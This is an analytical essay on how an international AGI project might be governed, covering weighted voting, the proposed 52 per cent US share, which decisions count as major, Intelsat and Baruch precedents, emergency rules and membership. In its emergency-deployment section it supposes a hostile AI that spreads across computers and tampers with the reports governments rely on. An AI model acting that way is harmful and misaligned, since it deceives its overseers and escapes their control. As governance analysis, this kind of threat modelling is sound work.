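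### Penrose's square-root rule

Banzhaf measured how much power a given set of votes gives. Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, had already asked in 1946 how much power each country should have for citizens of large and small countries to have equal influence on a joint decision.

A citizen affects the outcome of an international vote only if her vote decides the result at home and her country's vote decides the result abroad. Penrose assumed that each person votes yes or no independently, as if by tossing a coin. In a country of *N* voters, one vote is then decisive when the others split evenly, which has a probability of about √(2/(π*N*)). That is about 1 in 1,250 with a million voters and 1 in 12,500 with a hundred million. The larger country has a hundred times as many voters, but each is only ten times less likely to be decisive at home. For citizens of both countries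 to have equal influence, the larger country therefore needs ten times the voting power, so a country's voting power should be proportional to the square root of its population. Its number of votes need not follow the same rule, because a country's share of the votes can differ greatly from its voting power.

Forethought proposes an AGI project founded by nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Americans make up about 45 per cent of their combined population. On recent population figures, Penrose's rule would give the United States roughly 25 per cent of the voting power, Japan 15 per cent and New Zealand 3 per cent.

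The coin-tossing assumption is hard to defend. Voters follow parties, regions and national moods, so large elections are close less often than Penrose's formula implies. In 2004, Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi compared the formula with American and European election results and found that the chance of casting a decisive vote is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters. If they are right, giving every citizen equal influence requires making each country's voting power more nearly proportional to its population. Both Penrose's rule and this alternative also assume that a government votes as most of its citizens want, which makes little sense for a country without free elections.

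Still, the square-root rule is a useful benchmark for a group of democracies because it favours small countries much less than one vote per state does, and large countries much less than votes in proportion to population do. In practice, the strongest members have no reason to agree to it. Poland campaigned for a version of it during EU treaty negotiations in 2007 and failed. In an AI project, the United States would have to accept about a quarter of the power over something it could probably build without its partners. Forethought instead starts from the least influence that Washington might accept.

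### The votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives unusually exact shares. MacAskill expects to be wrong about many of the specifics, and publishes them so that others can criticise them. Votes follow equity, the members' ownership stakes in the project:

- The United States has 52 per cent.
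- Other founding members have 15 per cent. With eight of them, this can only mean 15 per cent together.
- Countries in good standing, which include non-members that keep to the project's limits on AI training, have 10 per cent. Half of it goes equally to each country and half by population.
- The remaining 23 per cent is for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries get votes.

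Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights or deciding when to deploy a model, need both a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

MacAskill's main reason for the American majority is that Washington would not otherwise join. He thinks the majority reflects the country's economic and political dominance, especially in AI, and that the most likely alternative to an international project is a project the United States dominates anyway. American control of ordinary business would also make decisions faster. He regrets that his small group of founders doesn't represent the world and is unjust to most people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control.

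The Intelsat precedent supports part of this reasoning. The United States could have built satellites alone but chose to give allies a say while keeping a majority. Richer mid-sized countries also accept small weighted shares elsewhere. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with about 1 and 3 per cent of the votes, according to Forethought's survey of voting rules, though losing a vote on a loan does them little harm. But the allies may be able to bargain for more than they did in 1964. Forethought points out in its Intelsat history that the United States needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories, whereas it had no such dependence for satellites. The allies' leverage will shrink once American companies own enough chips, so an ally that wants better terms should ask for them early.

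MacAskill acknowledges that the United States could decide most questions alone, because its 52 per cent of the votes would be enough to pass any ordinary decision. The other members could not pass or block such a decision even by voting together, so each would have a Banzhaf index of zero and the United States would have 100 per cent. Japan and Germany would have votes but no voting power on these decisions, as Luxembourg did in 1958, with far more money at stake. The other members' control therefore depends heavily on which decisions count as ordinary.

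The United States can block any major decision, because all other holders together have at most 48 per cent of the votes, well short of the two thirds required. MacAskill's draft treaty, in an appendix, lists enforcement of the project's agreements as a major decision and does not stop a member from voting on its own conduct. If the United States secretly trained a frontier model in breach of the treaty, the other members could not vote to punish it without American consent. If the treaty barred an accused member from voting, a two-thirds majority would take 32 of the remaining 48 points. The other founders have 15 and the countries in good standing have 10, so they would still need at least 7 of the buyers' 23 points. Punishing the United States would then be difficult but possible.

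Whether the United States can also *pass* major decisions alone depends on how one reads the plan. MacAskill gives it 52 per cent "of votes" in one place and 52 per cent of equity in another. Both can be true only if all the equity carries votes, yet companies may buy equity and get no votes. It is also unclear whether non-members in good standing vote with their share or only receive profits from it. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, which suggests that they do not. Suppose that the majority is a majority of the votes that exist, and leave out equity without votes. The results then vary widely:

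| Who has votes | Points of equity with votes | American share of votes | Can the United States pass a two-thirds vote alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone listed, with countries buying all 23 points for sale | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| As above, except non-members in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| Founders and countries in good standing, with all 23 points unsold or in companies' hands | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
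| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The United States' 52 points are two thirds of 78, so it can pass a two-thirds vote without any ally whenever 78 points or fewer carry votes. To prevent this, other countries must buy more than 1 of the 23 points on sale if countries in good standing can vote, or more than 11, nearly half, if they cannot.

Selling shares in stages would make this worse, because the American share would be highest when the project opened, just as members were choosing the company to build the AI and setting limits on its model specification. Later buyers could dilute American control only after those choices, which the United States might have made impossible to change.

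A treaty could instead require two thirds of all equity, including equity without votes. The United States would then always need 14.67 more percentage points, and every share held by a company would have the same effect as a vote against. The choice of what to count can decide the outcome. José Bustani, for example, lost his post at the chemical weapons organisation because the second vote on him left abstentions out of the count. An AI treaty should specify the total to which the fraction applies.

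Even on the reading most favourable to the allies, in which all 100 points carry votes, some countries' votes may have no effect. Suppose the eight other founders vote as a bloc, as do the buyers and the countries in good standing. The United States can reach two thirds with the founders (52 + 15 = 67) or with the buyers (52 + 23 = 75), but not with the countries in good standing (52 + 10 = 62). Those countries, which might number more than a hundred and fifty, can never turn a failing vote into a passing one. This result is less secure than Luxembourg's zero, because it depends on the founders staying together. If one or two of them refused to join the United States, the countries in good standing could make up the difference.

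MacAskill proposes a board of governors with a representative from every country that has more than 1 per cent of the investment. If eight founders split 15 per cent of the investment equally, each would have almost 2 per cent. If they split it by the size of their economies, the Netherlands would probably have just under 1 per cent, and New Zealand about 0.2 per cent. Unless founders were exempt from the rule, the Netherlands might then have no seat on the board, even though it makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips.

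### What the founders' consent adds

A major decision also needs the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The United States holds a veto through its weighted votes, so a major decision needs its support and that of at least five of the other eight founders. Any four of those eight can block a decision, including the four smallest.

When the United States can reach two thirds of the weighted vote alone, the other members' weighted votes do not matter, and only the consent requirement limits American power. The United States is then decisive whenever at least five of the eight allies agree, which can happen in 56 + 28 + 8 + 1 = 93 ways. Each ally is decisive when the United States and exactly four of the other seven allies agree, which can happen in 35 ways. The total is 93 + 8 × 35 = 373, so the Banzhaf index is 24.9 per cent for the United States and 9.4 per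 cent for each ally. By this measure, the allies together have three quarters of the power. The United States has about as much power as it would under Penrose's rule, New Zealand has far more, and Japan has less.

These figures overstate the allies' power because they assume that allies decide independently. Five of the nine founders (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance. If those five agree, they need only one more vote from Germany, Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands, and the United States could win it with a promise of chips or military protection, for instance. Requiring seven founders to agree would protect the allies better, since any three could then block a decision, but it would also make deadlock more likely.

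The founders' consent appears in the main text of MacAskill's plan but not in the draft treaty at the end, under which "major decisions are made by supermajority (⅔) vote share". This could easily be an oversight, because he meant the appendix as a plain-English sketch. But if governments signed the draft while 78 points or fewer carried votes, the United States could choose the developer, approve the model specification and release the weights without any ally's agreement. It could also amend the treaty, since amendments need the same two-thirds vote. That would fail one of MacAskill's main tests, that the project should make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

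Two changes to the text would close the gap with little loss of American control over daily business. The treaty could fix the American share at 52 per cent of the votes members can cast, regardless of how much equity companies hold or remains unsold. It could also require the founders' consent and extend that requirement to amendments, because otherwise a member able to pass amendments alone could remove the requirement.

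## Which decisions should need wide agreement, and what if there is none?

Under MacAskill's plan for Forethought, the United States can settle ordinary business with its own votes, so its allies' influence depends on which decisions are listed as major. Adding a decision to that list lets more governments stop an abuse, but it also gives a careless, slow or bribed government another chance to stall a project that may have to act within hours.

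### The decisions on the list

MacAskill's draft treaty names nine kinds of major decision. Two of them concern which countries may join or count as being in good standing. The other seven guard against different abuses, and a failure to agree has a different cost in each case:

| Decision | What a bare majority could do | What happens without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the model specification | Make the AI loyal to one country or person | The existing text stays in force |
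| Deploying a model | Expose every member to a dangerous system | The model stays unused |
| Releasing model weights | Give away something nobody can take back | The weights stay closed, and members can vote again |
| Choosing the company that develops the AI | Pick a firm that answers to one government | Work does not start, or the old contractor stays |
| Passing intellectual property to a company | Move control and income out of the members' reach | The project keeps it |
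| Amending the treaty | Remove all the other safeguards | The treaty stays as it is, mistakes included |
| Enforcing the project's rules | Punish a rival on a pretext | A violation goes unpunished |

Only the reason for the model specification comes from the draft. The right-hand column is a better guide to how strict each rule should be. If members cannot agree to release the weights, they can still release them next year, so a very high threshold does almost no harm. A deadlock over enforcement, however, benefits the violator. Deployment falls in between, since waiting is usually safe but could be disastrous during an attack.

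The list does not mention hiring or dismissing the project's director, so the United States could apparently replace a director with its own votes alone. By contrast, it needed two thirds of the votes cast to remove José Bustani as head of the chemical weapons organisation. It is also unclear whether "when to deploy a model" covers use inside the project, which is where the director caused harm in the coup Davidson and colleagues imagine. The draft covers bigger training runs better, because it requires a supermajority to agree on a responsible scaling policy, which ties further scaling to safety measures.

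### Intelsat's interim rules

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that MacAskill takes as his model, had a longer list of decisions that needed wide agreement. UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains its rules, which governments signed in 1964. A committee ran the organisation, and each member's votes equalled its quota, the percentage of the costs it paid. The committee had to try for unanimity, but if that failed, it could decide ordinary matters by a majority of the votes cast, which the United States had by itself.

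Fourteen matters needed wider agreement, including the type of satellite, budgets, charges, launches, contracts worth more than $500,000, new members' quotas and the fee paid to Comsat, the American company that managed the satellite system. To pass, each needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member, the United States, had. The United States therefore could not pass any of them alone, and the other members could not pass any without it because together they had fewer votes than it did.

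Forethought's history of Intelsat puts the initial American share at 60.1 per cent, but the treaty's annex lists 61.0. The annex is almost certainly right, because its nineteen quotas add up to exactly 100. Its figure also fits better with the guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent that Forethought reports. Countries that joined later could start with at most 17 per cent between them, and the founders' quotas shrank in proportion to make room. An American share of 61.0 could therefore fall no lower than 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6 per cent, while a share of 60.1 could have fallen to 49.9, short of a majority.

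The allies could veto decisions, but doing so was difficult. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, so even with all three on its side, the United States needed some European support to reach 12.5. The Europeans had 30.5 votes and could block a decision only if nearly all of them voted together. If Britain, France or West Germany sided with the United States and the three non-European allies, the decision passed.

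Even a united Europe could block the choice of satellite for the global system, and the budgets, contracts and launches needed to build it, for only 60 days. After that, the extra votes needed fell from 12.5 to 8.5, the number that Canada, Australia and Japan held at the start. The lower threshold did not apply to quotas, withdrawal or amendments. An AI treaty could make the same distinction, providing a way out of deadlock for work that has to continue but not for decisions that change who controls the project.

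Intelsat's formula would also close a gap in MacAskill's plan, under which the United States could reach the two-thirds threshold alone if few other shares carried votes. Intelsat's threshold rose and fell with the largest member's votes, so the United States always needed the same number of votes from others, however large its own share became.

Most decisions were unanimous, according to Forethought. The Americans may have compromised, or their partners may have seen no point in voting against them and losing, as Stone found at the IMF.

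### What the promise of later terms bought

The 1964 rules were openly temporary. In return for control at the start, the United States promised to negotiate permanent terms open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union, with every party having a say in general policy. Forethought describes this promise as largely a concession to Europe. The US State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues* reproduces an American position paper for talks in Rome in February 1964, where a conference of 22 governments represented the European side. Those governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology.

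The United States got a quick agreement and control over the decisions that mattered most to it, above all the choice of geostationary satellites, which stay over one point on the equator. These needed simpler ground stations than the medium-altitude satellites that the telephone company AT&T was developing, so they suited poorer countries that Washington wanted to win over from the Soviet Union. The Europeans got the technology, a share of the contracts where their firms were competitive, and another negotiation at a time when they expected to be stronger. The Americans also expected the Europeans to be stronger by then, so they tried to make the interim period last.

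The treaty aimed to have permanent terms in force by 1 January 1970, but they took effect only in February 1973, and the interim rules continued until then. The United States lost nothing by the delay but still kept its promise. Under the permanent agreement, in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), no member of the new board could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and the other members shared any excess equally, so the United States could no longer carry a majority alone. A new assembly gave every state one vote and decided matters of substance by two thirds of those voting. Comsat had given up managing the system by 1979.

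MacAskill wants to copy this sequence of interim arrangements followed by permanent ones. His draft treaty requires permanent arrangements within five years after AGI is developed, or by 2045 if that is sooner. A few years of American control over satellites decided which system the world would use but not who would be powerful in 1973, whereas five years of control over AGI might decide who is powerful afterwards. If AI speeds up its own improvement as sharply as Forethought fears, the allies would have nothing the United States still needed by the time they negotiated the permanent arrangements.

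Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance grows. If it refused, the allies would at least know where they stood. It would be worse if the United States made the promise in good faith and a later government saw no reason to keep it.

The treaty could reduce both risks by scheduling the renegotiation before AGI, for instance before the project trains a system able to do most AI research. It could also reverse Intelsat's default, so that the American share of the votes automatically falls to 40 per cent if there is no new agreement by then. A country strong enough to do without its partners could still ignore these clauses, along with the rest of the treaty.

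Intelsat's permanent agreement also set out who decides whether a matter is major, which MacAskill's draft leaves open. In Intelsat's assembly, a simple majority settled disputes about whether a matter was one of substance. That was safe because each state had one vote. In MacAskill's draft, major decisions "include" the nine kinds, with no rule for doubtful cases. If members settled those by ordinary vote, the United States could declare almost any new question ordinary. It would be safer to treat a disputed matter as major unless a supermajority agrees that it is not.

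### Vetoes, and who should lose them

A treaty can also give vetoes to named governments. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares the two approaches for the related problem of who should approve new rules for AI chips that enforce limits on their own use.

If a rule needs *k* of *n* votes, a state can block it alone only with at least *n* − *k* + 1 votes, or 34 out of 100 when 67 must agree. A state with fewer votes risks the others colluding against it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that the other states could slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one country uses, or force the leading developer to share its technology. Major states will therefore bargain for enough votes for a veto. The paper also allows that the power to overrule a single state could be desirable, as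 a check on concentrated power.

The best-known attempt to limit vetoes concerned nuclear weapons. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity. He insisted that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", which meant the Soviet Union could not use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The Soviet Union refused because it expected the Western majority to outvote it, and because the United States would have kept its bombs until the control system was working. The Commission adopted the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect.

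Baruch's principle suits a joint AI project, since a member that secretly trains its own frontier model should not be able to vote down its own penalty. But governments find the principle easiest to accept when they expect to be in the majority. The United States demanded it of a weaker rival in 1946, but would have the most to lose from it in an AI project. The rule also invites false accusations, because a majority could take away a member's vote just by accusing it. Inspectors whom the members cannot instruct should therefore establish the facts before any member loses its vote.

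The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American research group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty overseen by an executive council that would at first contain only the United States and China. A technical body would make decisions quickly, without waiting for a council vote, and its decisions would stand unless a council member vetoed them. The council could initiate action only by consensus.

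Deadlock mostly does no harm in a treaty that forbids something, because the ban stays in force. The exception is the limit on training, which Scher and colleagues set at 10²⁴ floating-point operations. Like MAGIC's limit, this one may have to fall as algorithms improve, and a government that wanted to keep the higher limit could veto the reduction. The draft partly avoids Baruch's problem by letting the United States and China each gather their own evidence of violations, and neither can veto the other's efforts.

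A joint project could borrow the idea of a technical body that acts first, such as a safety office that can halt a training run immediately, but it should not let a single government veto the halt. With that veto, the strongest member could cancel any halt it opposed. Overruling the office should require as many votes as deploying a model.

### When the project has only hours

Suppose a hostile AI is breaking into computers around the world, and the project has a defensive system that could find and remove it. The nine founders have one vote each. Under a cautious rule, any three can pause a system and seven must agree to deploy one. Under a simple majority rule, five votes are enough to do either.

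In ordinary times the cautious rule is better. A mistaken pause costs some weeks, while a mistaken release may be impossible to undo. Forethought's plan leans the same way, because the leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The reasoning can be put as a formula. Let *p* be the chance that the system is sound, *F* the harm from releasing a faulty one and *D* the harm from withholding a sound one. Releasing is better when *pD* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or

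*p* > *F* / (*F* + *D*)

If a faulty release is nine times as harmful as waiting, members should be more than 90 per cent sure that a release is sound before approving it. During an attack, the harm from waiting rises by the hour. Once it equals the harm from a faulty release, members need only be more than 50 per cent sure, but the cautious rule still requires seven votes.

The size of the problem depends on how well governments judge. Suppose that each has a 70 per cent chance of judging the defensive system correctly, independently of the others, and that a missing vote counts as a no:

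| Chance that members release the system | Seven of nine needed | Five of nine needed |
|---|---|---|
| It is sound, and every government votes in time | 46% | 90% |
| It is sound, and each government has an 80% chance of voting in time | 16% | 64% |
| It is faulty, and every government votes in time | 0.4% | 10% |

The cautious rule nearly eliminates faulty releases, but it blocks a sound defence more than half the time, and about five times in six when some governments are slow. Waiting for a second vote would give the hostile AI time to spread. If it doubled the number of computers it controlled every three hours, it would control 256 times as many after a day. The right to pause makes matters worse, because three governments could switch off a working defence, so an attacker would need to deceive or threaten only three.

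These percentages are illustrative, and governments would not really judge independently, because they would rely on the same reports from the project's staff. If the hostile AI had tampered with those reports, requiring more votes would add delay but little protection. A plain majority would not be a safe substitute either. The United States alone would have a majority under MacAskill's weighted votes, and a leader who wanted to misuse the AI could begin by declaring an emergency.

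A better arrangement is to hold the slow vote before an attack. The founders would test a defensive system and approve it by seven votes for a short list of actions, such as repairing members' software and isolating infected machines. In an emergency, any three governments from different regions could start it. Their authority would lapse after 72 hours unless seven founders extended it, and stopping the system in the meantime would take five votes instead of three. Nobody could change the model specification, release weights or amend the treaty under emergency powers.

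*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), 

a paper on how allies decide whether to retaliate, models that choice as a single weighted vote against a threshold. It sets aside rules with several stages as very unlikely to be viable for such a decision. That is a fair objection to any procedure that adds steps during a crisis, but *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* is about choices made after an attack, and here the slow stage comes before it.

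Approval in advance works only against attacks the members have roughly foreseen. A system they tested in spring may be useless against a hostile AI in autumn, and a replacement would need seven votes again. Under that pressure, the United States, as the strongest member, might well deploy the replacement without a vote, as Stone's account of powerful states would predict. An emergency rule that it could satisfy with two allies' votes would at least give it a reason to seek approval.

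## Who should be allowed to join, and what is owed to those outside?

A voting rule protects only the governments that have a vote. Each new member of a joint AI project brings money, chips or researchers, but it is also another government to persuade and another place from which secrets can leak. Countries left out have a reason to build their own AI faster or to steal the project's. The main proposals differ widely on which countries to admit.

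### Four designs for membership

MacAskill's plan, written for Forethought, starts with nine founding countries. He includes the Five Eyes countries because they already have arrangements for sharing secrets, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because chipmaking depends on them, which gives them bargaining power. He also expects a small group to agree faster. According to Forethought's history of Intelsat, the United States preferred to negotiate with a few countries for the same reason, and assumed that developing countries would accept its terms later.

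Any other government could buy shares afterwards if it accepted the rules. MacAskill wants China to join, so he leaves Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, off the list of founders. Taiwan could still invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization.

CFG's European institution, with up to 33 founders, would have two tiers of membership. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay much less and be limited to products run in the cloud and research that isn't sensitive. Each applicant would have a "champion", an existing member that handles most of the talks, so the whole membership would only need to vote at the end.

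Any state could sign the MAGIC treaty that Hausenloy and colleagues propose, but the project would choose its scientists for expertise, security and a balance of nationalities. It might base them in a neutral country such as Singapore. Only signatories would receive benefits, and they would stop selling AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to non-signatories.

The fourth design, which MacAskill considers as an alternative to his own plan, is a universal body under the United Nations. He thinks it would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but also less feasible, more generous to authoritarian governments and vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council, where five countries have a veto. But the Council need not run such a body. The International Telecommunication Union, for example, is a UN agency that gives each member state one vote. The veto would still matter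 if a country broke the ban on outside training, since only the Council can impose penalties that bind every UN member.

| Design | Speed | Secrecy | Legitimacy | Risk of a race with those excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine founders | Fast, if Washington agrees | Good, as five already share intelligence | Low: founders have about 9% of the world's people | High while China is outside |
| CFG's tiers | Moderate: many founders, but most share EU institutions | Depends on keeping partial members out of sensitive work | Good in Europe, weak elsewhere | Low at first, because the project starts behind and bans nobody |
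| MAGIC | Slow if it waits for both the United States and China | Good on paper, with many nationalities on site | Fairly high, since any state can sign | Low if both powers sign, high otherwise |
| UN body | Slowest | Weakest, if every member expects access | Highest | Lowest, if it ever opens |

The risk of a race depends less on how many countries are excluded than on whether any of them could build frontier AI. Excluding China alone would be enough to start one, though it would also be unfair to exclude 150 countries that lack advanced chips.

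### Pax Silica, a club that already exists

Governments have already formed one club around AI, the American-led Pax Silica, but its purpose is to protect the chips, minerals, energy and transport that AI depends on, not to build models. American officials signed its founding declaration in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel (VOA, 2026). ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, counted 25 signatories by August 2026.

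On 15 November 2026, ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: the six original signatories, plus Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls the protection of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure "a shared endeavor". It promises working groups but has no voting rule, budget or penalties.

Pax Silica is evidence of whom Washington picks when it is free to choose. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists seven of MacAskill's nine founders among the members in June, along with Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, which are not democracies. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts Taiwan as a member and notes that critics object to the absence of Canada, one of the nine. Washington seems to have chosen these partners for their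 chips, energy and money, which makes MacAskill's guess about an inner circle of trusted democracies less certain. Taiwan's membership also suggests that Washington would not readily leave it out to please Beijing.

The State Department said at the launch that the club was not meant to isolate anyone. But in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, described it as part of an AI race that the United States would win. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some observers called it a "club" whose insiders could control chokepoints in the chip supply. China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said the day after the San Francisco signing that China opposed ideological division and closed, exclusive groupings in AI. China has an interest in saying so, and has set up its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (Global Times, *China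 to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value*, 2026). Still, a country that sees its rivals pooling the inputs to AI has good reason to secure its own supply.

Trump and Xi met four days after the signing, so the club did not end talks between their countries. But Beijing would find it much harder to tolerate a project that claimed the sole right to build frontier AI.

### Should China be a founder?

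China is the only country apart from the United States with several developers near the frontier. If it stays outside, the project has to keep ahead of a capable rival and may not be able to pause for long for safety, though the ability to do so is one of the main reasons to have a joint project. The worldwide ban proposed in MAGIC would also achieve little without China.

MacAskill leaves China off the founding list because he presumes that the United States would refuse to include it. That is plausible while the two countries are in dispute over chip exports. Including China also raises a security concern, because a founder would see the project's methods and perhaps hold part of the key to its weights. With its own chips and engineers, China could make more use of a stolen copy of the weights than New Zealand could.

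Inviting China to join later avoids the argument but offers China very little. If it bought all 23 points of equity on sale and voted with every country in good standing, China and those countries would together have 33 per cent of the votes, just short of what they would need to block a two-thirds decision. In return, China would have to stop its own largest training runs. It would probably refuse, and the project would have offended Taiwan, whose factories the project depends on, without gaining anything.

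China could also join on terms similar to MAGIC's division between a wide ban and a narrow research group, accepting inspections and limits on training but getting no access to the weights. But an American-led project would then keep training while China stopped, and the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch plan partly because it offered a similar bargain. China might accept a limit that also stopped the project for a time, or demand equal control. Neither is likely unless both governments come to fear uncontrolled AI more than they fear each other, and progress so far has been slow. In mid-November, VOA reported that an emergency channel for serious AI incidents, which the two sides had discussed in September, was not yet working.

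### Should only democracies join?

MacAskill favours a coalition of democracies partly because he thinks it is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democratic country. He expects each member to demand checks because it will fear losing power to the others. He also argues that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want to be one than a single leader picked at random.

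The arithmetic supports the second reason if leaders have equal power. MacAskill and Hadshar assumed a 20 per cent chance that any one leader would want to turn the project into an autocracy. If the nine founders' leaders are independent, the chance that at least five of them, and so the median leader, want this is about 2 per cent. But the votes in MacAskill's plan are unequal. The American president could settle ordinary decisions alone, so the chance for those remains 20 per cent. Major decisions need the United States and at least five of the other eight founders, which lowers the chance to about 0.2 per cent. The claim therefore depends on which decisions are listed as major, and shared crises would weaken it further by making the leaders' intentions less independent.

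South Korea, one of the nine, shows why the assumed risk should not be zero even for an established democracy. In December 2024 its elected president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. Parliament voted to end it within hours, and he lost his office the following April. Stopping him might have been harder if he had commanded AI systems instead of soldiers, some of whom were slow to carry out his orders.

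Mutual fear, MacAskill's other reason, does not depend on members being democracies. Authoritarian governments also fear losing power to their partners, and China and the United States would probably insist on stricter checks against each other than Britain and the United States would. But they would not insist on protection for each other's citizens. An authoritarian member could use its share of the project's AI to watch and control its population, and other members might tolerate this to keep it in the project.

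International organisations can demand democracy more easily from applicants than from existing members. Spain asked for talks with the European Economic Community in 1962, under Francisco Franco's dictatorship, and joined only in 1986, eleven years after his death. Greece kept its place in NATO while a junta ruled it from 1967 to 1974. Its membership did not make NATO authoritarian, but NATO did not restore Greek democracy either. CFG suggests that democracy, human rights and the rule of law could be conditions of entry, with stricter standards for full members. Such conditions would need regular review, because a country that met them when it joined might later stop doing so.

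A rule that applies only to founders, as in MacAskill's plan, seems a reasonable compromise. It keeps the votes on the most dangerous decisions mostly with governments that voters can remove, and still leaves room for others to join. But it would be harder to negotiate than it sounds, given the partners Washington has chosen for Pax Silica.

### Should companies have equity, votes or neither?

MacAskill would let companies and individuals buy shares and receive profits but not vote or sit on the board. He expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which governments may struggle to raise on their own. He also thinks that selling shares would make the plan more acceptable to business, and that keeping companies off the board would make it more acceptable to governments.

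Investors can fairly object that, without votes, they could not stop governments from setting the price of the AI too low or giving it away. But giving companies votes would add to the power of their home countries. Most companies worth over $1 trillion are American. If those American companies bought 14.67 of the 23 percentage points on sale, they and the United States would together hold two thirds of the votes. The US government could not be sure of every company's support, but it controls their export licences and many of their largest contracts.

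Companies can also gain influence without owning shares. Comsat, the company that managed Intelsat's satellites, also represented the United States on Intelsat's governing committee. Telecommunications carriers owned half of Comsat and chose six of its fifteen directors, while the president appointed three. If a government appointed an AI company as its representative, a ban on company votes would be ineffective, so the treaty should require members to send public officials.

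Shareholders without votes could still press their governments for early release and wide sales, because they profit from both. The project could instead borrow, as the World Bank does when it sells bonds to finance its loans. Lenders receive a fixed return, so they have less to gain from a hasty release, though members would have to guarantee the debt. CFG's design has another weakness. It requires public control but would let firms that fund particular programmes share the intellectual property, and an exclusive right to use a powerful method could be worth more to a firm than a vote.

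### The terms for countries outside

In MacAskill's draft treaty, a non-member is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train a model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations without the project's permission, and has not attacked its members. It receives:

- a share of the profits;
- paid access to some models over the internet, and trade in products that AI has developed;
- a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty;
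- a "fair share" of resources that become newly valuable.

Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. If AI goes into most goods and services, this would be an almost complete embargo. Even a non-member in good standing would depend on the project, because only members could buy frontier chips, and it would rent AI that the project could switch off.

The 10 per cent of profits reserved for countries in good standing is smaller than it sounds. If the project earned $1 trillion a year, paid it all out, and every UN member qualified, Nigeria would receive about $1.7 billion, or $7 per person. If AGI automated most of the economy and profits were a hundred times larger, the payment could transform the country. Because the pool is fixed at 10 per cent, each country would also gain a little whenever another lost its good standing. Fixed national shares would remove this bad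 incentive.

None of this explains why people should accept rules they had no vote on. One answer is that a limit on training protects them from dangerous AI, whoever builds it. Another is that the likely alternative, an American project that makes no promises to anyone, would be worse for them. These are good reasons for a government to accept the offer, but they do not give the project a right to impose its terms, particularly when it threatens an embargo on those who decline.

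The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, is the closest precedent for an unequal bargain. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being while the others promised never to acquire any. Nearly every state joined, partly because the treaty bound its neighbours too. India refused, calling it discriminatory, and later tested nuclear bombs. States without the weapons at least signed the treaty themselves and could vote at its review conferences, whereas under MacAskill's plan the project would set and change the training limit, and its members would decide who was in good standing.

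Observer seats would give outsiders information, which reserved equity does not, since it gives them money but probably no influence. CERN has observers, and guests at the launch of Pax Silica included Taiwan, the European Union and Canada. By Bean's count, Taiwan and the EU later became participants, while Canada did not. An observer at an AI project might learn of a dangerous release in time to object, but the members could discuss it elsewhere, as the United States does when it settles important IMF matters before the board meets.

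A right to join later is worth more if members cannot reject applicants who meet the conditions. Intelsat promised such a right to every member of the International Telecommunication Union. The Soviet Union stayed out and in 1971 launched a rival, Intersputnik, which remained small. India was absent from the first Pax Silica grouping, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, but was among the ten signatories in San Francisco. MacAskill's draft, however, allows a supermajority to reject an applicant that is willing to pay and obey the rules. A treaty could set the conditions in advance and let a rejected country appeal to outside arbitrators.

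Outsiders' claim to a say is strongest for the rules that bind them. The treaty could require a majority of the countries in good standing to approve any change to the training limit, and let arbitrators decide whether a country had broken the limit. Urgent reductions to the limit could take effect at once and lapse after six months unless a majority approved them. The founders would still control the AI.

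### Bargaining as a bloc before joining

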